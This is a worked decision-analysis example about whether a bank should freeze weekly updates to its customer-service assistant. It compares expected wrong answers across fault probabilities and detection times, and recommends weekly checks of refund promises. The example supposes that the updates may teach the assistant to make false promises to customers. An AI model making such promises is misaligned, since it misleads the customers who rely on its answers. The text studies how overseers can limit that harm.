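Suppose the bank's assistant has 50,000 conversations a week and gets an update every Monday. Each update prevents 200 wrong answers a week if the updates are sound, but adds 600 if they are teaching the assistant to make false promises. The bank thinks there is a 40% chance that they are faulty. The assistant's existing errors are the same whether or not the bank freezes learning, so the bank only has to compare the effects of future updates.

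Over four weeks, the first update would affect answers for four weeks, the second for three, the third for two and the fourth for one, which makes ten weeks of effects. Stopping sound updates would therefore cost 2,000 wrong answers. Continuing with faulty ones would cost 6,000 if nobody noticed. If $q$ is the chance that the updates are faulty, $H$ the harm of continuing with faulty updates and $S$ the cost of stopping sound ones, the bank should freeze when

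$$qH > (1-q)S, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

With $q$ = 40%, continued learning leads to an expected 2,400 wrong answers and freezing leads to 1,200, so the bank should freeze. But this assumes the fault would stay hidden until customers saw their monthly statements. If the bank finds the fault sooner, it can restore the old checkpoint and avoid most of the harm.

| Time to find the fault | Harm of continuing with faulty updates | Freeze if the chance of a fault is above | Decision at 40% |
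|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 600 | 77% | Continue |
| Two weeks | 1,800 | 53% | Continue |
| Three weeks | 3,600 | 36% | Freeze |
| Four weeks | 6,000 | 25% | Freeze |

Whether the bank freezes learning depends here on how long it takes to find a fault. If the bank put the chance of a fault at 30% or 50% instead of 40%, it would still freeze in the four-week case and continue in the one-week case. It would do better to check a sample of refund promises against its own records every week, which could make the freeze unnecessary.

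Quick detection is a weaker reason to keep learning on when the errors are serious. If each false promise does ten times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer, 600 of them in the first week do as much harm as 6,000 ordinary wrong answers, and the bank should freeze learning even if it would find the fault within a week.
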